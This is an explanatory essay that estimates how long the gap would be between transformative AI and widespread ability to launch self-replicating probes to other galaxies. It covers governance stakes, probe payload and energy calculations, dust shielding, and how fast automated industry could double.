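# How much time would separate transformative AI from cheap launches to other galaxies

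## What is being timed, and why the end date matters

Transformative AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including research and engineering. If robots then took over most physical work as well, factories could build more factories without human labor, and production could grow very quickly, a process researchers call an industrial explosion. If this growth continued, industry could eventually have the resources to send spacecraft to other galaxies, which is far out of reach today. "The window" means the time between transformative AI and the point at which many separate actors, such as states or companies, could each launch such spacecraft. Its length matters mainly for governance, because rules about launches are easier to settle while almost nobody can launch.

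### Self-replicating probes and Dyson swarms

A spacecraft that reached another galaxy with only its own equipment could do very little there. Proposals for intergalactic travel therefore rely on self-replicating probes, which use rock and starlight at the destination to build copies of themselves and other machinery. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann's posthumous writings, published in 1966, and many authors call the machines von Neumann probes. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares such a probe to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that then produces many acorns. Only the payload, the part that starts building on arrival, has to survive the whole trip, so the sender supplies just a small machine for each galaxy, plus some spares.

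Launching probes to distant galaxies takes a great deal of energy because the universe is expanding, and only probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light (written c) can get there at all. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe launched now could still reach. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that a few hours of the Sun's full output would send probes to all of these galaxies, if the payload weighed only tens of grams.

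The Sun gives off more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. To tap it, an actor would build a Dyson swarm, which is many separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its output. Unlike the solid shell often pictured, separate collectors do not have to withstand large internal forces, so fairly ordinary material would do. A swarm is also useful while it is being built, because the earliest collectors can power the mining and manufacture of more. A launch programme might start long before anyone had completed a full swarm, one that intercepts nearly all the Sun's light.

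### Where the clock starts

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes a sequence in which AI matches the whole human research effort, technology then advances much faster, and finally robots replace human labour in industry. Timing could start when AI does most research or, perhaps years later, when AI and robots together do all physical work. Forethought expects the last stage, the industrial explosion, to begin fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots.

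The window starts with transformative AI, which comes before full robot automation. From then on, AI can work on robots, launchers and probes even if the factories are not ready, and governments can see that full automation and cheap launches may follow. Starting the clock at full automation would leave out some of the most useful years for making rules.

By late 2026 AI had not reached this point. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that AI was solving long-standing open problems in mathematics and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Robots lagged well behind. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years, and its figures imply that fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots are made a year.

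Forecasts of the start date vary, and policy could move it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Such a delay might also shorten the window, because robot makers and space companies would keep building in the meantime, and transformative AI would arrive in a world with more robots and space hardware.

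How much that matters depends on how far space industry gets by then. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) lists some of the plans. SpaceX unveiled a satellite in June 2026 that serves as an orbital data centre, ahead of a regulatory filing for up to a million of them, and its long-range vision includes making solar cells on the Moon. Ivliev rightly presents these as commercial ambitions. He also proposes a useful milestone between the start and end of the window, when a civilisation can maintain an industry beyond its home planet that extends itself with little human involvement, though nobody is close to that yet.

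### Where it stops

The interval could end on any of several dates. The earliest is the day somebody could launch one working probe to another galaxy. Some time later, a single firm or state might be able to afford a whole programme, with probes for a great many galaxies. Later still, many actors would be able to do the same.

The window ends when the ability to launch is widespread, because one way of controlling launches stops working then. While only one or two actors can launch, everyone else knows whom to bargain with and inspect, but once many can, all of them must hold back at once. If, for illustration, each capable actor had an independent 5% chance of launching against the others' wishes, the chance of at least one such launch would be 5% with one actor, 64% with twenty and 92% with fifty. Real actors would watch and influence one another, so the exact numbers mean little, but it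 is hard to avoid the conclusion that the risk rises with the number of capable actors.

The window can be treated as closed once an agreement among a handful of known parties would no longer cover everyone able to launch, though no particular number of parties marks that point. When this happens depends largely on the smallest installation that can launch a probe. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal for policing settled star systems, similarly argues that how much surveillance a system needs depends on the minimum requirements for building and launching a fast probe. If a launcher needs a noticeable share of the Sun's output, few actors will ever own one. If a modest solar farm in space is enough, the number of owners could climb quickly.

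The window before anyone launches might never close. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers it fairly likely that an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement in AI, would leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others. That power could stop anyone else from launching, though the world would then be relying on its judgement alone. The date of the first possible launch still matters a great deal, because the leading power may itself want to launch.

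### Why a launch is hard to undo

Calling a probe back is possible in principle, because radio signals travel at c and would catch up with it. If a probe travelled at 99% of c, a message sent one year after launch would reach it about a hundred years after launch. The probe would need a working receiver, and its builders would have had to program it to obey. Forethought also imagines machines that build a radio telescope array on arrival to receive further instructions, so a launch need not fix everything that follows. Only the probe's designers would have that option. Anyone else would have to chase it with a faster probe, and whether they could overtake it depends on how close to c the first one is travelling.

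A stray launch is serious if the probe can replicate itself, because it can grow into an industry that launches more probes, whereas an ordinary spacecraft that goes to the wrong place is one lost spacecraft. Kipping models how far such copying could spread. He assumes that galaxies occasionally produce a self-spreading technology, that it expands at 10% of c, and that the earliest cases appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If such a technology arose more often than about once per million galaxies, it would fill half the universe by today. The model has three parameters and doesn't allow for fronts that stall or machines that break down, so it describes the most aggressive kind of expansion.

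Early arrivals might also keep what they take. Forethought argues that if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, the first allocation of star systems could last indefinitely, apart from trade and gifts. Nobody knows whether defence will have that advantage. If attack turns out to be easier, the first allocation would matter less, but there would be much more war in the settled galaxies.

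Distance rules out the usual remedy of punishing offenders afterwards. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response, and each would have reason to leave it to others. Forethought concludes that violations have to be prevented, which in practice means the rules have to apply before the probes leave. 80,000 Hours, writing about weapons in space, suggests that arms control may be easier before any actor has built or tested the weapon. It adds that countries may be unusually willing to put self-interest aside on questions that only matter over very long timescales. If so, that willingness will probably fade as launches get closer and start to look like a near-term interest, which is another reason it matters when the window closes.

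### The window as a sum

Four stages lie between transformative AI and widespread launch capability.

| Stage | It ends when | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Robots do nearly all physical work | Industrial growth, which speeds up before automation is complete |
| Growth | Industry commands the power that a launch needs | The later part of automation; development |
| Development | Someone has a working launcher and probe | Automation and growth, except for full-scale building and testing |
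| Catch-up | Many other actors can launch too | All the earlier stages, since rivals are growing and designing as well |

Adding the four lengths as if each stage waited for the one before overstates the total. Most of the design work on a launcher needs computers and laboratories more than it needs a Dyson swarm, so it can go on while industry grows. Full-scale construction and testing cannot, because it uses the power that growth provides. A better approximation is

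window ≈ the longer of (automation + growth) and (design) + full-scale building and testing + catch-up

Suppose, as an invented example, that automation takes 5 years, growth 10, design 8, full-scale building and testing 2, and catch-up 3. A plain sum gives 28 years, and the formula gives 20. If design took 12 years instead of 8, the answer would still be 20, because automation and growth would together take 15. One more year of growth would add a year to the window, so it is mainly worth refining the estimates for stages that determine the window's length.

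Catch-up is the lag between the first actor becoming capable and many others doing so. It includes only part of the time the followers spend on their own build-up. If a rival has a quarter of the leader's industry and both double every year, the rival reaches any given size two years later. Stealing designs would shorten the lag, and obstruction by the leader would lengthen it.

Transformative AI should affect the development stage most directly. In Forethought's model, a hundred years of technological progress in ten requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, close to one doubling a year. In its conservative case, AI research effort grows well above that rate, about fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers. Research also needs experiments, though, and thinking faster does not make a physical test run faster. Forethought replies that abundant AI labour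 would choose better experiments, simulate many of them and use robots to run the rest. That seems a fair answer for a launcher. It is less convincing for the probe, which has to work after millions of years in flight, longer than any test can last. Engineers would have to rely on accelerated tests and many spares.

### What kind of evidence this is

No one has built a self-replicating probe or a Dyson swarm, so the estimates cannot rest on a track record. Much of the case comes from exploratory engineering, which Armstrong and Sandberg describe as working out which techniques known physics permits and future scientists could plausibly reach. They also assume that, over the long term, people can do deliberately anything that happens in nature and can automate any task they can perform. Seeds and bacteria copy themselves, so by these assumptions machines can too.

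The weak point, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge, is that showing something to be possible is much easier than saying when, or how, anyone will build it. Their payload estimates run from 30 grams, by analogy with seeds, to 500 tons, from a detailed 1980 design that made very cautious assumptions. Physics alone does not narrow that range, which spans a factor of more than ten million. They considered self-replicators and AI plausible "over the next few millennia", which is too wide a window to help anyone planning for decades. They also call the time between technological civilisation and mass expansion incredibly brief, but they are comparing it with billions of years, so even a delay of ten thousand years would count as brief. The dates have to come from other sources, mainly economic models and data on how fast factories and robots can reproduce themselves.

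The sky looks empty, which might be evidence that launches are harder than calculated. If they were easy, older civilisations could have filled this part of the universe by now. Ivliev's explanation is that civilisations rarely reach a self-extending industry beyond their home planet. If he is right, automation and growth are the hard stages, and estimates that treat both as routine are too short. But life or intelligence may be so rare that nobody was there to try, in which case the empty sky is almost no evidence about how hard the machines are to build.

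## Working out what a launch needs

The size of the smallest installation that can launch a probe depends mostly on energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the energy by choosing a payload, adding the fuel it needs to stop, picking a speed, allowing for losses on the way and multiplying by the number of galaxies. Because these steps multiply one another, a modest change in an early step can alter the final figure by a factor of thousands.

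### The payload and the fuel to stop it

Armstrong and Sandberg settled on a payload of 30 grams, including the AI and the arms it would use to handle material. Information adds little to the weight because DNA stores almost 10²¹ bits per gram, so a few grams would hold the AI and its blueprints. The small mass of the machinery is harder to justify. They base their case on living things that copy themselves, such as the lightest acorns, at one gram, and bacteria, at less than a trillionth of a gram. A machine on an asteroid would have a harder job than an acorn because it would have no soil or air, but it could carry tools that evolution never produced, such as lasers.

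Their upper bound of 500 tonnes is the weight of the self-copying part of the engineer Robert Freitas's 1980 design. It would have needed 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fusion fuel slowly.

A fixed launcher would supply the speed, so the probe needs no fuel to get going. It does need a way to stop, and Armstrong and Sandberg assumed a rocket. A rocket must carry the fuel for its last stretch of braking through all the earlier stretches, so its starting mass grows exponentially with the speed it has to shed. The relativistic rocket equation gives the exact relation:

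Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the rocket must lose, u is the effective exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the final mass, which here is the payload. The exhaust speed depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy, through u/c = √(2η − η²). Fission converts about 0.08% of its fuel's mass, fusion about 0.4%, and the antimatter engine used in this calculation about 18%. After a deduction for the 5% of the rocket that is structure, the effective exhaust speeds are 4.0%, 8.4% and 57% of c, respectively.

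Solving for the mass ratio gives m₀/m₁ = [(1 + Δv/c) / (1 − Δv/c)] raised to the power c/(2u). For a fission probe braking from 50% of c, the bracket is 1.5/0.5 = 3 and the power is 12.6, so the ratio is about a million. A 30-gram payload therefore needs a 31-tonne probe.

| Speed to shed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% of c | 0.2 kg | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
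| 99% of c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes |

The last fission figure is about one and a half times the mass of Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a feasible speed for each engine and rounded the mass up: 35 tonnes for fission at 50% of c, 15 tonnes for fusion at 80% and 5 kg for antimatter at 99%. They also considered a 1 kg probe with no main rocket, launched at 99% of c towards galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe would slow it down instead.

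### How many galaxies each speed reaches

At 50% of c, probes could reach about 116 million galaxies, which are now up to 4 billion light-years away. At 80%, they could reach 762 million galaxies up to 7.6 billion light-years away, and at 99%, 4.13 billion galaxies up to 13.3 billion light-years away. One line of the 2013 paper gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but its tables and the arithmetic show that the unit should be gigaparsecs, a thousand times larger.

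In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts the limit for light itself at 16.5 billion light-years and counts about 20 billion galaxies inside it. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, and at their density the same sphere would hold about 7 billion. Totals from different authors can therefore differ by a factor of three just because they count different galaxies.

A probe that coasts loses momentum as space expands, and this slows a slow probe much more than a fast one. By the time the universe has doubled in scale, a probe that left at 99% of the speed of light is still moving at 96%, while one that left at 50% has dropped to 28%. Halving a coasting probe's launch speed therefore cuts the number of galaxies it can reach by more than a factor of eight. Ord uses a factor of eight, because volume grows with the cube of distance, but his figure is for craft that keep up their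 speed by stopping along the way and accelerating again.

The cube rule predicts that probes at 80% of c should reach 53% as many galaxies as probes at 99%, and that probes at 50% should reach 13% as many. The shares calculated in 2013 are 18% and 2.8%. Ord estimates that coasting can cut the reachable distance by as much as half, and the 50% probes are close to that worst case. An actor who rushed out fission probes at 50% of c would leave about 97% of the galaxies to whoever later managed 99%.

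### Spare probes

The space between galaxies contains a little dust. At 99% of c, a grain weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram, roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, hits with 800 kilojoules, which Armstrong and Sandberg compare to a grenade blast. They assumed that a probe survives anything smaller, and then calculated how many to launch so that one should get through:

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

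Here d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area (which they set at one square centimetre), and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For the farthest galaxies, the formula gives about 31 probes, which they rounded up to 40. Slower probes hit the grains less hard and travel less far, so two per galaxy are enough at 50% or 80% of c.

R grows exponentially with frontal area, so an unshielded probe has to be extremely thin. With a frontal area of one square centimetre, the 35-tonne fission probe would be a uranium needle about 18 kilometres long. At 50% of c, a frontal area ten times larger would shorten the needle to under two kilometres and still keep R below two. At 99% of c, the same increase would raise the number of probes needed for the farthest galaxies to almost 10¹⁵.

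Ten times as many large grains would have the same effect. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way and its near neighbours. But by their own formula, sending 40 probes to each galaxy would still get one through at distances up to about 1.4 billion light-years. A sphere of that radius holds only about 5 million galaxies, roughly a thousandth of the number the same probes reach in the standard case.

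### The energy of one launch, and of all of them

The kinetic energy of a probe is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For the fission probe, γ is 1.155 and mc² is 35,000 kg × 9 × 10¹⁶, or 3.15 × 10²¹ joules, so the kinetic energy is 0.155 × 3.15 × 10²¹, or 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules), so one launch would use about ten months of the world's supply. A launcher that wastes half its power would use about 20 months of supply per probe, and a little over three years of supply for the pair of probes that each galaxy needs.

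The table gives the same calculation for all four cases.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No main rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed | 50% of c | 80% of c | 99% of c | 99% of c |
| Probe mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Galaxies in reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion | 4.13 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Energy per probe (joules) | 4.9 × 10²⁰ | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ |
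| Energy for all probes (joules) | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 9.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Time on a full swarm, 30 g payload | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Time on a full swarm, 500 t payload | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The 2013 paper lists the 1 kg probe's energy as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is ten times too high. The total for that case matches the correct value, so the error did not affect it.

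The "six hours" in the paper's title is the launch time in the fusion case. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If a full swarm turns a third of that into useful power and the launcher wastes half of what it receives, 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts go into the probes. Supplying the 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules they need then takes 21,600 seconds. Six hours is the longest of the four times for the light payload. It includes only the time to power the launches, not the time to build the swarm, the launchers and 1.5 billion probes.

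Launch energy is proportional to payload. A 500-tonne payload is 17 million times as heavy as a 30-gram one, so half an hour becomes 938 years. A fission probe carrying 500 tonnes would weigh about 580 million tonnes, and launching it would take 13 million years of the world's present energy supply. That would require a large part of a Dyson swarm.

With the light payload, one actor could launch long before a swarm existed. Supplying the energy for one fission launch over a year, including launcher losses, takes about 31 trillion watts, while the world now uses 19 trillion on average. Solar collectors with one-third efficiency at the Earth's distance from the Sun could supply that power if they covered 68,000 square kilometres, a square about 260 kilometres on a side.

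Antimatter would cut the energy further. Forty of the 5 kg probes, enough for one very distant galaxy, take about two and a half months of the world's present energy supply. But Armstrong and Sandberg counted only the fuel's rest energy, as if factories could make antimatter without losses. If the factories were 1% efficient, the energy per probe would rise about fifteenfold, and the 2.3 hours in the table would become about a day and a half.

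### The launcher

Armstrong and Sandberg did not work out the launcher in detail. They point to coilguns, which pull a projectile along with timed magnetic fields, and to lasers and particle beams, and say it would be very surprising if none of them worked. The launcher's length is simple to estimate, because an object under a constant acceleration a needs a track of length (γ − 1)c²/a. At 100 times Earth's gravity, reaching 50% of c takes a track about 95 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and reaching 90% takes nearly 800 times that distance.

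Harder acceleration shortens the track. At 10,000 times Earth's gravity, reaching half the speed of light takes a track only about as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. Electronics in guided artillery shells survive roughly that acceleration, so a 30-gram machine might too. A long uranium needle would break if pushed from behind even at 100 times Earth's gravity, so the launcher would have to pull on it along its whole length.

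Power is a separate constraint from energy. On the 100-gravity track, the fission probe accelerates for about two days while absorbing nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ watts, around 140 times the world's average power use. The 260-kilometre array could gather the energy over a year, but the owner would also have to store it and release it in two days. A launcher is therefore a much bigger undertaking than its energy requirement suggests. A beam needs no track but still needs the power. Structures on this scale would also be hard to hide.

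*Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (Gould, 2022) proposes a way to reach the Andromeda galaxy without building a launcher. A spacecraft would fall towards the giant black hole at the centre of the Milky Way and swing close past a smaller black hole orbiting it, whose motion would fling the craft towards Andromeda at about 10% of the speed of light. If the craft passed too close, tidal forces would tear it apart, even if it were a steel box only ten metres across, so it would have to be aimed to within about a kilometre. It would stop at Andromeda by making the same manoeuvre in reverse.

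An actor with no swarm could in principle send such a craft, so reaching another galaxy does not strictly require large-scale industry. But it would be a poor way to get ahead, because the craft would take several million years just to reach the centre of the Milky Way, and at 10% of c it could reach only a small fraction of the galaxies open to faster probes.

### Braking without fuel

A more cautious designer might start with a payload of about a tonne, including repair equipment, and put tens of tonnes of shielding in front of it. If a fission rocket had to slow the probe from 50% of c, a one-tonne payload would require a launch mass of about a million tonnes. Launching one such probe would take more energy than the world now supplies in 20,000 years.

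The alternative is to brake against the thin gas around the destination. A magnetic sail is a loop of superconducting wire whose field slows the craft without fuel by deflecting charged particles in its path. According to *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (2017), turning back protons at relativistic speeds typically takes a current of a million amperes, and braking is slow because the gas usually has less than one particle per cubic centimetre. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016) reports that the drag also weakens as the craft slows, so getting down to orbital speeds of 10 to 100 km/s takes a long time.

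If the sail slowed the craft to 5% of c, a small rocket could stop it. By the rocket equation, a fission probe would have to begin this final braking with only about 3.5 times the mass it brings to rest, compared with a million times if it braked from 50% of c. The sail adds mass, though, and a loop that carries a million amperes will not fit inside a 30-gram payload, so this approach suits heavy probes.

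Suppose the whole probe weighs 50 tonnes and leaves at 90% of c. Its kinetic energy is 5.8 × 10²¹ joules, about ten years of the world's current energy supply. If many probes fail, the sender might want 100 to 1,000 for each galaxy, or roughly a trillion in all. Launching them would take a full swarm about three years, assuming the same losses as Armstrong and Sandberg. That falls between their figures of six hours and 11,400 years, at about 4,000 times the first and 1/4,000 of the second.

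The two designs imply very different dates for the first launch. Sending a 30-gram payload and its spares to one galaxy would take a few years of today's world energy use, while sending the 50-tonne probe and 100 spares would take about a thousand years' worth. The Sun emits that much energy in a moment, but only someone with a large industry in space could launch the heavier design.

### Which assumptions could raise the cost most

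The payload assumption could raise the cost most, by up to 17 million times, and has the least evidence behind it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) refers to extensive earlier work on the feasibility of self-replicating probes, but a probe that is feasible at some size may not be feasible at 30 grams. A 30-gram machine could build up to 500 tonnes in 24 doublings. The early doublings are the hardest, because the machine would have to refine metal and make computer chips with almost no equipment, and on Earth both take very large plants.

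Copying errors might also stop the growth. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) gives a toy model in which each generation of machines works slightly less well than the last, and with the chosen settings copying breaks down after 45 generations. Growing from 30 grams to the mass of Mercury takes about 83 doublings, so the probe would fail with those settings. But the model assumes that damage accumulates. Machines could prevent this by checking each copy against a stored master, as computers do with files, so the problem seems manageable.

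The fission engine is the next most sensitive part. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that it releases 90% of the energy in its uranium-235, and they cite current reactor designs that could exceed 50%. At 50%, the launch mass rises from 31 tonnes to about 3,500, and one launch takes as much energy as the world now supplies in around 80 years. The original fission programme already needs about a third of Mercury's uranium-235, based on their estimate of the planet's uranium, and at 50% it would need about forty times the planet's total.

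The same engine has two other problems. The calculation assumes the whole rocket burns away until only the payload remains, but even a good design needs something like a kilogram of uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction. Every kilogram of engine still attached at the end of braking adds about a thousand tonnes at launch. Uranium-235 also decays, with a half-life of 700 million years, so a probe travelling at 50% of c would lose half its fuel in the first 400 million light-years, a tenth of the way to its farthest targets. With half the usable fuel gone, the launch mass would have to be about 300 times greater.

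Engineers might avoid the decay problem by carrying thorium, which has a half-life of 14 billion years, and turning it into fissile fuel on arrival. The fusion probe has a similar problem because tritium, one of its two fuels, has a half-life of 12 years. Helium-3 is stable and could replace the tritium.

The expansion of space offsets part of this by slowing the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg left it out of their rocket masses, which made their estimates conservative. A fission probe that arrives after the universe has doubled in scale has slowed to 28% of c, and the rocket equation then gives a launch mass of about 40 kg. But that doubling takes roughly 11 billion years, and almost no uranium-235 would be left by then, so only the thorium version could benefit. With antimatter, launch mass is less sensitive to efficiency, rising only about sixfold if the energy released is halved. But the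 probe would have to keep more than two kilograms of antimatter away from ordinary matter for the whole journey, and no one has shown how to do that.

Long-lived electronics are a problem for every design. Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017) estimated in *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* that cosmic rays would displace fewer than 10¹¹ of the roughly 10²³ atoms in each cubic centimetre of a small probe every year. With error correction, data can survive that for a million years. After a billion years, up to a thousandth of the atoms could have moved, which is a serious problem for transistors because their working part typically relies on impurities at around one atom in a million. Cosmic rays are probably sparser between galaxies than in the Milky Way, where the estimate applies, and at 99% of the speed of light the probe's clocks run seven times slow. Both effects would help a probe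 on its way to Andromeda much more than one with billions of years ahead of it.

The probe would also need working sensors and a way to steer, because it would have to correct its course during the trip. Its launchers would be aiming at a galaxy as it looked billions of years earlier, and a galaxy that drifts sideways at 300 km/s moves a million light-years every billion years. A machine that can build factories could perhaps rebuild its own parts in flight, but it would need repair equipment and spare material, which would add to the payload. So the durability problem is mostly another reason to doubt the 30-gram estimate.

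The remaining difficulty is dust inside the Milky Way, which the probe meets at the start of its journey. Most of the research concerns short trips to nearby stars. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated that at 20% of c, dust wears away half a millimetre of a probe's surface for every 3 × 10¹⁷ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre that it passes through. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) gives the same half-millimetre for the trip to the nearest star. *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023) recommends a shield of 1.5 to 3 mm for that trip, and notes that heavier shields need more launch power. A probe travelling from the Sun's position straight out of the galaxy's disc would pass through about 10²⁰ hydrogen atoms per square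 centimetre. If wear grows in proportion, it would lose around 17 centimetres.

Faster probes also need protection from the gas, because each hydrogen atom strikes like a particle from an accelerator. Hippke and colleagues estimate that a probe travelling at 99.5% of c needs at least about ten metres of titanium. A shield of that length with a cross-section of one square centimetre weighs 4.5 kg, which would roughly double the mass of the antimatter probe if the probe dropped the shield before braking. If the probe had to keep the shield while braking, the launch mass would be close to half a tonne.

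Shields of this kind protect against gas and small grains, but a single large grain could still destroy the probe. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) notes that there is no theory of how grains at such speeds collide with solid material, and suggests a thick front shield or a layer of ice that the craft keeps renewing. If large grains followed the size distribution that Armstrong and Sandberg used for dust between galaxies, an unshielded probe leaving the disc at 99% of c would hit more than a thousand dangerous grains per square centimetre. Most dust models contain very few grains larger than a micron, so the true number is probably far lower, but nobody has measured it reliably.

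Armstrong and Sandberg accept that direct launches from the Sun may not be feasible, and suggest staging points a few kiloparsecs outside the galaxy, on the order of ten thousand light-years away. They call the delay negligible on a cosmic scale, though it would put off the first intergalactic launch by ten thousand years or more. But an actor could send a self-replicating probe to the staging point as soon as it had a launcher. That probe could travel more slowly and would need less energy than one sent directly to another galaxy, so the launch to the staging point is the one that matters for timing the window.

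## Estimating how fast automated industry grows

Even with a 30-gram payload, launching one fission probe over a year takes more power than the whole world uses now. How soon anyone could supply that power depends mostly on how long automated industry takes to double in size. Published estimates of this doubling time range from a few days to several years.

### Why industry could grow so fast, and why it starts late

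An economy today cannot make much use of extra factories because nobody would be free to staff them. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots that could do physical work would remove the labor shortage because factories could make them too. The economy could then put most of its output back into robots, machine tools and power plants, and the larger it grew, the more it could add each year.

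Some machines would dig ore, some would make steel and some would assemble other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The doubling time is how long the whole system takes to double.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025, *The Industrial Explosion*) expect industry to take off after AI does, because AI will master office work before physical work. They also expect industry to grow more slowly than AI, because the technology behind AI improves faster. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while they think robots take between one and four years to double in efficiency. A company can also copy a finished AI model to thousands of computers quickly, but it can't produce a new generation of robots until it has the ore, parts and buildings.

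In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill nevertheless argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in industry than in software. One reason to agree is that better software depends on new ideas, which may become harder to find, whereas industry can double by building more of the factories it already has.

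### From directing people to building at tiny scales

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, because people are available before capable robots are. In studies of mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average one. They estimate a gain of about twofold from better-directed workers and threefold from better-run firms. Including people who move into manual work, they estimate a total gain of about tenfold within a few years.

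That figure looks high. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so retraining every office worker would not come close to doubling the manual workforce. The gain from better management may also be smaller. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* cites data in which a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one, and he attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Davidson and Hadshar compared firms further from the average, which explains some of the difference between the two estimates.

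People can only work so efficiently, so the next stage is the fully autonomous robot factory, in which AI-run machines do every job, including making more machines, and growth can compound. The last stage is nanotechnology, machinery that builds things at very small scales. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area for their weight, which lets them take in material more quickly.

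### Where the one-year figure comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories using today's physical technology would double in about a year. Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what they cost. The value that American manufacturing adds each year is roughly half the value of its buildings and equipment, so if all of that output went into new factories, their total value would double in about two years. Two years is slightly too short because the calculation leaves out the equipment in the mines and power stations that supply the factories. But AI could run factories better, which they think might shorten the time by a factor of two to four, so they arrive at a year or less.

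Their other method starts with a humanoid robot that works as well as a person and costs what robots cost now. It would earn back its price in about five months. But building more robots also takes factories and machine tools, which raises the doubling time to one or two years. Design and management might make up half of a robot's cost, and if AI did that work, the doubling time would fall to about a year. They give this method less weight, and their appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the last doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

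Binder uses a much more detailed account of the economy, the input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry in a year, such as the electricity and ore that aluminium smelters buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by only a couple of percentage points. Binder took the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and added data on each industry's buildings and machines and how fast they wear out. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, using a method that von Neumann devised.

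An economy with only steelworks and machine shops is enough to show how this works. In this example, robots do all the labour and count as machines. The numbers are invented.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Steel used up | Machines installed |
|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | $0.20 | $1.50 |
| Machine shops | $0.40 | $0.50 |

A tenth of all machines wear out each year. Let S be the yearly output of steel, M the yearly output of machines and g the growth rate. All the steel goes into making steel or machines, and all the machines either replace worn-out ones or add to the stock:

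S = 0.2S + 0.4M

M = (g + 0.1) × (1.5S + 0.5M)

The first equation gives S = 0.5M, so if the shops make $100 million of machines a year, the steelworks must make $50 million of steel. The steelworks need $75 million of installed machines and the shops need $50 million, a total of $125 million. Of the $100 million of new machines, $12.5 million replace worn-out ones and $87.5 million add to the stock. The stock grows by 87.5/125, or 70% a year. Growth compounds continuously because new machines start work at once, so the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.70, or about one year.

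Binder gets a similar answer from real tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. He finds that a fully automated economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stopped. Those figures include delays of a month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates.

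Binder also counts the cost of replacing workers with robots and computers. A $30,000 robot that works nearly all the time would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. The computing power needed to match a human brain is much less certain, and the estimate he uses spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, and factories kept today's hours, the doubling time would rise from about 15 months to just over two years. That slowdown matters, although he describes the effect of such a cost increase as insignificant in his later article.

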